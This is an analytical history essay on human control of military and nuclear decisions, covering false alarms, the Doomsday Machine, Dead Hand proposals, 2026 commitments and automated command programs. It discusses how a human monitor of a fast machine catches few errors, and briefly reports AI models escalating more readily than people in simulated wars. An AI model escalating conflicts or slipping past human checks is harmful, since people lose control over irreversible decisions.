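Wiener's objection about speed grows stronger as machines get faster, even if they become equally more accurate. Suppose an officer can check one action a minute, chosen at random. A machine takes 6 actions a minute and gets 10 percent of them wrong, so the officer finds a mistake about every ten minutes. A new machine is 100 times as fast and 100 times as accurate. It takes 600 actions a minute and gets 0.1 percent wrong, which is the same number of mistakes per minute. But the officer now finds a mistake only about every 17 hours, and in that time about 600 others go through. Software that flagged doubtful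 actions would help if its designers had foreseen the kind of mistake that occurs. An officer who sees almost no mistakes is also likely to stop looking, as Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951.

A more capable machine may better understand what people mean by victory, which would weaken Wiener's comparison with magic, but it will also find more ways to raise a badly chosen score. Wiener saw a related conflict in slavery, where masters wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought complete intelligence and complete obedience could not go together.

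Weizenbaum's objection applies however capable machines are, but it becomes harder to uphold as they improve, because refusing their help means giving up more. The objection about speed has a practical remedy, making the machine wait for a person before any irreversible step. This sacrifices some of the speed that made commanders want the machine.

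## Why did nuclear planners keep a person in the decision to retaliate?

The argument from speed was strongest for nuclear retaliation. Missiles left far less time to respond than bombers did, and nobody could recall a missile after launch. Yet the United States never let a machine decide to retaliate. This was partly because American planners found ways to depend less on a fast decision and learned that their warning computers sometimes reported attacks that were not happening.

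### Six minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and one fired from a submarine takes about 15, according to Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They think a president may have at most six minutes to decide what to do. The rest of the time goes on finding out what is happening and carrying out the order. Suppose that warning staff need 8 minutes to detect and assess an attack, aides need 4 to reach the president and explain the options, and crews need 12 to receive the order and get their missiles away. Then

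*time to decide = flight time − assessment − briefing − launch*

*30 − 8 − 4 − 12 = 6 minutes*

The submarine's missile would land nine minutes before the reply could leave. A computer that assessed the attack in one minute would give the president more time to think about the land-based missile, 13 minutes in all, but the reply to the submarine would still be two minutes late. Automating the president's choice would save six minutes, but it would remove the president's thinking from the decision.

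### Four policies

The deadline matters only if American missiles must leave before the enemy's land. That depends on which policy a country adopts.

| Policy | How it works | When someone must decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding out the attack | Forces that survive strike back | Hours or days later | The attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave when sensors report an attack, before it lands | Within minutes | A false alarm starts a war |
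| Predelegation | The president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions | When the conditions arise, at a lower level | A commander misjudges the situation or disobeys |
| Automatic retaliation | A machine fires when its sensors meet a condition | Years earlier, when someone writes the rule | A bad sensor or rule starts a war that nobody can stop |

Launch on warning is the only one of these policies that requires a president to decide within minutes. Its appeal depends on how many weapons would survive an attack if the president waited. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads in silos and 1,000 on submarines at sea, and a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of those in silos but no submarines. A president who launches on warning can use all 2,000. A president who waits has 1,100 left and knows that the attack was real. Launching on warning therefore gains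 900 warheads at the risk of starting a war by mistake, and if 1,100 are enough to deter an enemy, the gain is not worth that risk.

Waiting works only if somebody survives to give the order and can reach the forces. Eisenhower's answer to this problem was predelegation.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower began giving advance permission to use nuclear weapons, starting with the air defense of American territory. The National Security Archive (2010) reports that war plans of the period envisaged using thousands of air-defense weapons against Soviet bombers, and it considers the deployment of these weapons dangerous because of the advance permissions. Proof that presidents had given such permission came out four decades later, in the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

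In May 1957 Eisenhower issued guidelines for broader authority, which William Burr later published in full. Turning them into detailed instructions took more than two years. Eisenhower approved a version in early 1959, subject to revision, according to the National Security Archive. He approved the finished instructions late that year. Those who received the authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

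Commanders could order nuclear retaliation on their own authority only under strict conditions. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, from the Office of the Historian, reproduces, with long deletions, the instructions to Strategic Air Command. The instructions required that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact" occurred, that officers had authenticated it by procedures the president had approved, and that it was impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a draft of February 1957 that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and targets and required them to report to the president at once.

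The instructions permitted commanders to fire if there had been an attack, it was authentic, and nobody answered. A programmer could write these conditions as a rule, but a commander who doubted the reports could hold back. The surviving text on retaliation also requires an attack to have already happened, so a radar warning alone would not have been enough, though the deleted passages may have allowed more. Bombers, unlike missiles, could also be recalled after launch. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed that commander to tell manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

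Later presidents kept the arrangement in some form. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports signs in the documents that Kennedy and Johnson continued the instructions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. American planners were thus willing to let the president delegate the decision, as long as it went to another person.

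### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, took the idea of automatic retaliation to its limit. He imagined a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to bombs powerful enough to kill everyone on earth. The country would publish a list of forbidden acts, such as exploding five nuclear weapons on American soil. If the sensors detected any of these acts, the computer would set off the bombs. Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine and used it to test ideas about deterrence that sounded reasonable in milder forms.

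Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a summary of the book by the Hudson Institute, a think tank he later helped to found. The machine does well on most of these. Nothing could be more frightening. It is inexorable because an enemy can't bribe or intimidate it, and persuasive because anyone can understand the rule. It might even be cheap compared with fleets of bombers and missiles that a country has to keep replacing. Kahn also granted that it would minimize accidents and miscalculations, though that seems generous given how warning computers later performed.

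Herman Kahn objected that a Doomsday Machine would not be controllable enough. Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* quotes his objection that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". If an ordinary deterrent has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given decade, and a failure kills 100 million people, the average loss is 2 million lives. A Doomsday Machine ten times as reliable has a 0.2 percent chance of failing, but a failure kills all 3 billion people then alive, so the average loss is 6 million. The machine is therefore the worse choice, even though it makes war much less likely.

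Kahn also objected to a version without the computer, in which leaders would set off the bombs themselves. He doubted that any country would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. In an extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he predicted that each side would rush to publish its list of prohibited acts first, and that both lists would probably begin by banning the opponent's Doomsday Machine. Two machines with incompatible rules could destroy the world without either government choosing war.

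The economist Thomas Schelling, writing at the same time, saw some use in a partial loss of control. A country's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would destroy that country. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move closer to the edge, where either might slip.

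Suppose the enemy would lose 5 units by backing down in a dispute, and each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The enemy does better to back down once the risk of war exceeds 5 percent, because 5 percent of 100 is 5. The country making the threat needs to accept only a small risk of disaster, and a threat to take that risk is easier to believe than a promise to choose disaster outright.

Herman Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine would either do nothing or destroy the world. Thomas Schelling compared brinkmanship to two climbers approaching a cliff edge one step at a time, when either can stop. This gradual approach works better if both sides have some idea how large the risk is, but neither superpower could know how often its own warning system would give a false alarm.

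### Three false alarms

On October 5, 1960, a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, sent a warning of a large missile attack to NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defense command in Colorado. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its signal took about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and the computer matched the echoes with pulses the radar had sent later, which made the object seem only a few thousand miles away. Nobody had programmed the computer to reject echoes from the moon. NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States that day hard to believe.

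The alarm of November 9, 1979, was far more convincing. UPI (2019) reports that the computers treated a missile drill as a real attack and the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched the attack officers expected, an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. A local fault also seemed unlikely because the warning appeared at several command posts. But the posts were receiving the same false data, so their agreement was little evidence of a real attack. Edwards had thought that this kind of dependence could often be safely ignored in technical sensors.

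Kimball (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command aircraft took off. Officers meanwhile checked directly with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to reach its assessment, according to the National Security Archive. That would have been more than half the flight time of a submarine-launched missile.

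On June 3, 1980, warning screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to the Black Vault's *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*. The numbers looked wrong, but bomber crews started their engines anyway. The warning computers continually sent test messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a faulty chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. The same thing happened three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers contained the second alarm before it reached the formal conference they had held on June 3. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but the emergency command aircraft stayed where it was.

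One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Kimball writes that an aide called him on June 3, 1980, to report 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979 and adds that Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the system might mislead people from time to time. But he wrote, in a memo quoted by Time, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. Nobody could have been that sure, but his distinction between steps that can and can't be reversed was sensible, and crews had in effect followed it. They started engines within minutes in response to computer warnings because they could shut them down again.

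### What the alarms show about people

The alarms are strong evidence against letting a computer launch missiles based on one display. A rule to fire when the screens showed more than 1,000 missiles would have started a war in 1979. The alarms are weaker evidence that people have good judgment about nuclear attack. No attack was coming on any of those days, so an officer who ignored every alarm would also have had a perfect record. Nobody knows whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack in time. And if people had believed one of the false alarms, we would probably not have a careful history of it.

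A second source of information did much to resolve the 1979 alarm, and a computer can compare two sources as well as a person can. The 1960 case is better evidence for human judgment, because Slemon considered Khrushchev's travel plans, which no warning system recorded. A designer who had forgotten to account for the moon would probably not have thought to include them.

None of the three alarms came during a direct confrontation between the superpowers, when officers would have had more reason to believe them. Between November 9, 1979, and June 6, 1980, the system falsely showed a large attack on at least three days out of about 210, or one day in 70. If a real attack would be certain to appear on the screens, then by Bayes's rule an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 70. On a quiet day the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000, and an alarm raises it to roughly 1 in 1,400,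 so officers are right to doubt the screen. In a severe crisis the chance might already be 1 in 50, and the same alarm raises it to almost 60 percent, so a sensible officer might believe a false alarm from a faulty chip.

A person in the loop guards against technical faults better on ordinary days than in a crisis. Riding out the attack, which means retaliating only after warheads have landed, protects against them in both situations, because when the warning is false, no warheads land.

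### A dead hand for America?

The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them and could not communicate with the Soviet leaders, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. On this account, Perimeter was closer to Eisenhower's predelegation than to Kahn's machine. It may have made waiting easier, since leaders who doubted a warning knew that retaliation would follow if they died.

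In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a more automatic system. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving too little time for the existing system. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that such a system, an American dead hand, should remain "a dead issue".

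The argument that new weapons leave less time to respond is stronger for some weapons than for others. A hypersonic glide vehicle travels at nearly 20 times the speed of sound, but the warhead of an ordinary long-range missile is roughly as fast, so the glide vehicle does not arrive much sooner. Stealthy cruise missiles are a more serious problem because the defenders may not see them coming. But even a fast computer can't respond in time to an attack that no sensor has detected. Better sensors would help a president as much as they would help a computer.

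Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces that could survive a first strike. They thought this would require a radical change of plans, such as moving land-based missiles by road and rail, and would mean accepting many American deaths. But American submarines already give a president much of this ability, and an automatic reply would not stop the first missiles from landing either. Lowther and McGiffin also called AI "no panacea" and admitted that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, the way it had learned the game of go. Wiener had raised this problem in 1960.

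They repeated the proposal five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, pointing to China's growing arsenal and Russia's nuclear threats. Larger arsenals are a reason to worry about whether American forces and communications would survive, but they are not evidence that software would judge an attack correctly. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms-control officials, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. It also mentions AI models that escalate more readily than people in simulated wars.

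Another argument for automation concerns credibility rather than speed. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer would not hold back because retaliation was irrational, so a threat to let one launch may be easier to believe. They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Each person read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Each was randomly assigned a version in which the Russian threat was vague, explicitly nuclear, or explicitly nuclear with an automated system to carry it out.

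Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. Automation added to these effects in all three studies, though not consistently. It also had drawbacks for the country making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament. The public, though not the politicians, also thought an automated threat was more likely than a non-automated one to cause an accidental nuclear war.

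This is modest evidence that automated threats can be persuasive in a written experiment, where participants are told that the system exists. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was on and that no leader could secretly switch it off, even though the government would have good reason to keep such a switch. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that other countries may adopt automation to gain leverage, but they do not recommend it.

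### Commitments in late 2026

American law favors human control of nuclear weapons but does not yet clearly ban automated launch. Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This wording covers what happens after the president decides, so it does not stop software from interpreting the warning or recommending a response.

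In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter language in the annual defense bill. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). AI could still help select nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The House passed its own version of the defense bill in July, but the Senate had not passed one by mid-November, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) described negotiations on a compromise. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a larger package that might include the defense bill, as Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. The bill expires if Congress does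 not finish by January 3, 2027.

The international commitments are political promises. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ruling out any "major military operation" without a human. The 2026 commitment is broader than the 2024 principle but vaguer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put it in a written statement.

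Older forms of arms control have weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other nuclear agreements. Agreements on AI are easy to accept because neither government has to give up a weapon, but they are hard to verify. An inspector who saw a launch officer at a console could not tell how much the officer was relying on the software.

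A president who accepted a computer's warning and approved its first recommendation within six minutes would probably satisfy all of these commitments. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed that the two governments agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the term for different amounts of automation.

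## What happened when the armed forces built automated command systems?

The Pentagon was much readier to bring machines into command for decisions other than whether to launch nuclear weapons. In the half century after SAGE, it spent heavily on four programs that put the arguments about speed and information into practice.

| Program | Promise | Design | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Military Command and Control System, 1962–1996 | The president could direct forces anywhere within minutes | Linked sensors, command posts, computers and communications | Many billions of dollars, spread over separate budgets |
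| Igloo White, 1967–1973 | Bombing would choke off supplies moving through Laos | Sensors along the roads, relay aircraft and a computer center that supplied targets | About $1 billion a year |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | AI would help commanders plan and cope with surprise | Software that applied experts' rules | About $1 billion in all |
| Future Combat Systems, 1999–2009 | Light forces would win by finding the enemy first | Vehicles, robots and sensors on one wireless network | Roughly $20 billion spent of a planned $160 billion |

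### Orders to the whole world

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials in Washington had trouble reaching their own forces and embassies. Overloaded circuits kept President Kennedy from telling South American leaders what he planned, and the Soviet Union had almost certainly learned of the blockade of Cuba hours before he announced it. That same month, according to Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara issued a secret directive for a Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which officers called "wimex". According to GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the system was supposed to let the president and the secretary of defense receive warnings, assign missions and direct the major commands.

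McNamara wanted commanders on the spot to keep making routine decisions, while anything that might escalate would go to the top. The computers and circuits would carry and sort information for people in Washington. In the Army's terms, the system automated control, and it moved some command decisions to people higher up, not to a machine.

Most of the equipment already existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had to connect it, but they received no money or permanent staff for the job, and the services kept buying the computers and radios that suited them.

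The system performed impressively in its first test. On March 10, 1964, Soviet fighters shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over East Germany. The news reached the Pentagon in four minutes and the White House, the State Department and the CIA within six. President Johnson asked for a full report by noon, and the Pentagon received it at 11:15. The test was easy, however, because radar operators had watched the aircraft disappear and Washington didn't have to send an order in time to save it.

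### Twelve hours to move one ship

In June 1967, while Israel was at war with Egypt, the Joint Chiefs decided to move the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, farther from the two countries' coasts. Washington and its commanders in Europe issued five messages about moving the ship, but none had reached it when Israeli aircraft attacked at 12:10 Greenwich time on June 8. Torpedo boats followed, and the attacks killed 34 Americans and wounded 75.

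NSA's *Remember the Liberty* reprints a House subcommittee's reconstruction of what went wrong:

1. The first order told the ship to stay at least 20 nautical miles from Egypt. It waited in the Pentagon's message center for more than 14 hours before clerks sent it to the responsible headquarters in Europe. The ship's copy went to the Philippines by mistake.
2. At 23:50 on June 7 the Joint Chiefs' staff telephoned the Navy's headquarters in London and raised the distance to 100 miles. Officers there drafted an order but held it until they had written confirmation.
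3. The *Liberty*'s copy of that confirmation also went to the Philippines. Staff there corrected the address, but the new route ran back through the Pentagon, where clerks misread the address and sent the message to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland. The agency filed it.
4. The European headquarters repeated the order by two routes. A relay station in Germany lost one copy. The other spent more than two and a half hours getting from an Army station in Asmara, in what is now Eritrea, to a Navy station less than a mile away.
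5. The commander of the Sixth Fleet acknowledged the order at 04:45 on June 8 but did not release a message to the *Liberty* until 09:17. He used the ordinary message system instead of the voice radio. The message went to Greece by mistake, and the Navy finally broadcast it three hours after the attack.

If the *Liberty* was 13 miles offshore and could make about 17 knots, it needed five hours to get 100 miles out. The telephone call to London came more than 12 hours before the attack, and the fleet commander's acknowledgment more than 7 hours before it, so an order to the ship at either point would have left enough time. By 09:17 fewer than three hours remained. Faster machines would have shortened the wait in the Pentagon, but the order reached the ship's fleet commander with time to spare, and people caused the delay after that.

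The wait in the Pentagon had a cause that more computers could make worse. The message center had a large backlog of traffic with higher priority. In a simple model of a queue, where messages arrive at random,

*average time at the station = 1 ÷ (messages it can handle per hour − messages that arrive per hour)*

If a station can handle 100 messages an hour and receives 90, messages take an average of 6 minutes to get through. If it receives 99, a tenth more, they take an average of an hour. Encouraging everyone on a network to report more can therefore delay an important order. Priority labels help if senders choose them well, but the first *Liberty* order was sent at the third of four priority grades.

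Seven months later North Korean vessels surrounded another intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*. By Pearson's account, the ship sent an urgent warning at 03:50 Greenwich time on January 23, 1968. The warning reached naval headquarters in Japan by 04:13 and stayed there for 47 minutes, partly because staff had to reword it for a less secret network. It reached the Joint Chiefs more than two and a half hours after the ship sent it. A second warning, sent at 04:18, also traveled by a special intelligence channel and reached the Pentagon in 21 minutes, two minutes after a boarding party had come aboard.

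These times are uncertain. In a memo, the NSA complained that the House subcommittee, whose report Pearson draws on, had misrepresented how long the critical messages took. But even if the messages had arrived instantly, Washington would have had only about 45 minutes to find aircraft within range and decide whether to fight North Korea.

In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with 31 people aboard. Three reports about it took between 38 minutes and three hours to reach the Pentagon. Pearson thinks that officials at each relay point stopped to consider whether to pass on news that nobody could confirm, and a faster circuit would not have removed their uncertainty.

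### Thirty-five computers

The system's computers were another problem. GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979) counts 158 different computer systems at 81 places during the 1960s, and few of them could exchange data. In 1971 the Pentagon signed a contract with Honeywell for standard machines, and GAO records that 35 of them went to 27 sites.

This made the equipment uniform, but the new computers were built for batch processing, which Licklider had ridiculed eleven years earlier as a way to direct a battle. When engineers tried to link the machines into a network, the software could not handle the traffic. In a March 1977 exercise, four headquarters tried to use the network 772 times and failed 477 times. At Readiness Command, 247 of 290 attempts failed.

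John Bradley, an engineer at the agency responsible for the network, had been warning that it did not work, and the exercise figures supported him. After the exercise he took his complaint to an official of the National Security Council. The agency fired him two months later, citing his "false and misleading statements" about the network as one reason.

Honeywell said the Pentagon had asked in 1970 for more than the technology of the day could do. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980) rejects this explanation. In December 1970, ten months before the Pentagon signed the contract, the auditors had told Congress that better technology was already on sale. They also found that no single person or office controlled the program's budget.

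GAO's most serious criticism was that after almost 30 years of using computers in command, the Pentagon still had not defined what information its commanders needed, preferring to let the system "evolve". The Pentagon called the report inaccurate and misleading. It favored evolution because earlier systems for NORAD and the Strategic Air Command had begun with full specifications, and by the time contractors delivered the equipment, the commanders wanted something else.

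GAO was right about the computers. A general in a crisis can't wait for a batch job, and that was clear without a detailed specification. But GAO was too hopeful that the Pentagon could write down a commander's needs once and for all. Nobody listing those needs in 1966 would have included one ship's distance from the Egyptian coast. GAO's later *The World Wide Military Command And Control Information System* notes that the Pentagon expected modernization to take ten more years. The old system stayed in service until 1996.

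### One truck on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In Laos the Air Force went further and used computers to choose targets. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads. In 1966 scientists advising the Pentagon proposed planting sensors along the trail and bombing whatever they detected. McNamara wanted an alternative to bombing North Vietnam and approved the idea. The scientists had warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with this system, perhaps quite soon.

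The Air Force called the sensor system Igloo White. A signal passed through it roughly like this:

1. **Planting.** A jet flies along a road and drops a row of metal darts. Each buries itself in the ground, leaving only an antenna that looks like a small plant.
2. **Detection.** At night a truck drives past. A dart picks up the vibration and sends a radio signal.
3. **Relay.** An aircraft circling overhead passes the signal to a center at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand.
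4. **Calculation.** IBM computers compare the times at which successive sensors reacted. If two sensors 500 meters apart go off three minutes apart, the truck is moving at 10 kilometers an hour. It should reach a crossing 5 kilometers farther on in half an hour.
5. **Assessment.** An analyst looks at the pattern on a screen and judges whether it is a truck, a convoy or a thunderstorm.
6. **Strike.** A controller sends an aircraft to the predicted spot. In some attacks the aircraft's own computer released the bombs, and the crew never saw the target.

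Step 4 applies the 1944 gun director's equation to a truck. The Air Force could bomb a target within minutes of receiving a signal, but people still judged the target and ordered the attack.

The sensors themselves worked fairly well. Early in 1968 the military moved many of them to the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, where they detected North Vietnamese troops assembling for attacks. The base's commander later estimated that without the sensors his casualties would have been almost twice as high.

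On the trail it was much harder to tell what the bombing achieved. For the dry season of 1970–71 the Air Force first claimed more than 16,000 trucks destroyed and several thousand damaged, but later reduced the number destroyed to about 11,000. The CIA thought North Vietnam had only about 6,000 trucks on the trail and at home, and it routinely discounted the Air Force's claims by 75 percent. A Senate staff report in 1971 noted that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed North Vietnam to own. North Vietnam was importing trucks, so its losses could exceed its stock at any one time, but the Air Force's first figure would mean replacing the whole fleet more than twice in one season.

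The errors came from how crews counted kills. They attacked at night, often through cloud or trees, and counted a truck as destroyed when they saw a fire or an explosion. Reconnaissance aircraft found few wrecks the next morning. Airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" consumed the wrecks before dawn.

Gun directors had improved because they measured and corrected their errors. Igloo White counted the trucks going in but had no reliable measure of the supplies coming out, so the Air Force could repeat the same mistake for years. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with hundreds of tanks and heavy guns, which it could not have done if its supplies had been cut off.

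The North Vietnamese had also adapted, as the scientists predicted. They built bypasses, hid trucks by day, laid fuel pipelines and brought in more anti-aircraft guns. Many accounts say they also fooled the sensors with recordings of truck engines, though the evidence for this is thinner. They hardly needed the recordings. A supply officer who spreads 100 trucks over ten roads and expects to lose 20 can send 125 so that 100 still arrive, and the bombing then costs money without reducing the supplies delivered.

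### Westmoreland and van Creveld

General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, drew a more hopeful lesson. In an October 1969 speech as the Army's chief of staff, he predicted that within ten years forces would use sensors, computers and automatic fire control to find, track and target an enemy almost instantly. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes the printed version, in which commanders would be "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama".

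Westmoreland had good evidence from Khe Sanh, where the attackers had to approach a known place and anyone moving outside the wire was an enemy. Most of the war in South Vietnam lacked those conditions. A sensor could count the people walking down a path at night but couldn't distinguish guerrillas from farmers. The Army had no automated battlefield in 1979.

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld drew the opposite conclusion in *Command in War* (1985). He argued that commanders have always sought certainty, and that better communications tempt them to seek more of it. A headquarters that receives more reports notices more gaps and asks for further reports to fill them. The staff grows to handle the reports, decisions move up to whoever has the most information, and the people fighting spend more of their time answering questions. In one of his examples, an American company is in a firefight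 while its battalion commander circles overhead in a helicopter, with more senior commanders above him, all asking for information on the radio.

Suppose each report leads headquarters to ask a certain number of further questions, *q*, and each answer counts as another report. Then

*total reports = first reports ÷ (1 − q)*

If each message prompts an average of 0.5 further messages, ten reports from the field lead to 20 messages in total. If a better network makes asking easier and the average rises to 0.9, the total rises to 100. Above 1, the total keeps growing until people stop answering.

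Pearson found something similar in Washington, where incidents such as the 1964 shootdown "created an insatiable demand for information". Johnson had four telephones and two teletypes in his office. Van Creveld proposed organizing forces to need less information, by giving junior commanders a clear purpose and the freedom to act on it.

His argument describes Vietnam well but is too strong as a general law. SAGE reduced its radar reports to a few tracks on a screen, so its officers had less to read than the people who had plotted with grease pencils. Officers guiding a fighter to a bomber know exactly which facts they need. The demand for information grows without limit when nobody knows which facts would settle the question, as when officers try to find out whether a war is going well.

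### Rules for a fleet

The next program tried to help commanders reason better rather than give them more data. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing program. Reynolds writes that the initiative's founding plan promised humanlike planning and reasoning. One of its showpieces was a Navy battle-management system meant to help commanders quickly make sense of "unpredictable" situations.

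At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, the Navy tried out FRESH, an *expert system* that kept track of ships' readiness. Expert systems are programs that apply rules collected from experienced people. One rule might be to look for a replacement within two days' sailing if a destroyer's sonar fails while its group is hunting submarines. When a ship broke down, FRESH showed which missions would suffer and suggested ships that could take its place. This was useful staff work, but a long way from managing a battle.

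Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticized the plan in 1984. They pointed out that DARPA was offering AI as a remedy for unpredictable events, although such programs failed most badly in situations their designers had not foreseen. Their criticism was sound for expert systems. If a ship is damaged but can still fight, and the rules recognize only "ready" and "not ready", the program will report one or the other without indicating that neither fits.

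Adding rules did not solve this, because rules can conflict with each other. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and one with 1,000 has almost 500,000. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) notes that people could no longer maintain the rule-based systems of the 1980s as the rules multiplied. The historian Emma Salisbury, cited by Reynolds, judged that the program had mixed results and generally fell short of its promises about AI because of technical obstacles and a shortage of money.

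The greatest success was in logistics. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American planners had to move hundreds of thousands of people and their equipment to Saudi Arabia. Their software ran on the old Honeywell machines and could take days to show whether a plan was feasible. DARPA's contractors quickly built a replacement, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), based on the agency's planning research. Planners used it to help move an Army corps from Germany to the Gulf.

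Suppose the corps fills 60 ships, and the plan has them all unloaded by day 10. If the port can handle four ships a day, unloading takes 15 days. DART could chart the growing backlog. A planner might send 20 ships to a second port that unloads two a day, run the plan again and find that both ports finish on day 10. Before DART, checking each change took so long that planners could try only a few.

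DARPA officials later said that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. That is a sponsor's estimate and hard to check, because nobody knows what the deployment would have cost without DART. Much of the benefit also came from good displays and quick simulation, with only a modest amount of AI. Even so, DART let a person ask "what if?" and get the answer in time to use it, as Licklider had wanted in 1960.

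### Lifting the fog of war

The 1991 victory over Iraq persuaded many American officers that information technology had transformed war. *Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) describes how the Pentagon studied this idea. Andrew Marshall, head of its Office of Net Assessment, had his assistant Andrew Krepinevich study whether warfare was changing fundamentally. They used the term *revolution in military affairs* for a change in which new technology, doctrine and organization together greatly increase what armed forces can do. By 1994 at least five Pentagon task forces were studying the concept.

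Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, became its best-known advocate. He hoped networks of sensors would lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty Clausewitz had described. The Gulf War was a weak test of this hope, because Iraq kept much of its army in open desert for months. Tomes also finds that the forces changed less during the 1990s than talk of a revolution suggested.

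Some officers worried that the revolution would give commanders more information than they could handle. In *Technology and Command*, McClure (2000), an Air Force lieutenant colonel, expected the new sensors to produce "paralyzing information overload". He proposed studying a "machine commander" that would make some command decisions and carry them out without waiting for a person. His reasoning closely fits van Creveld's account, since the military would first install machines to collect more information and then need other machines to process it.

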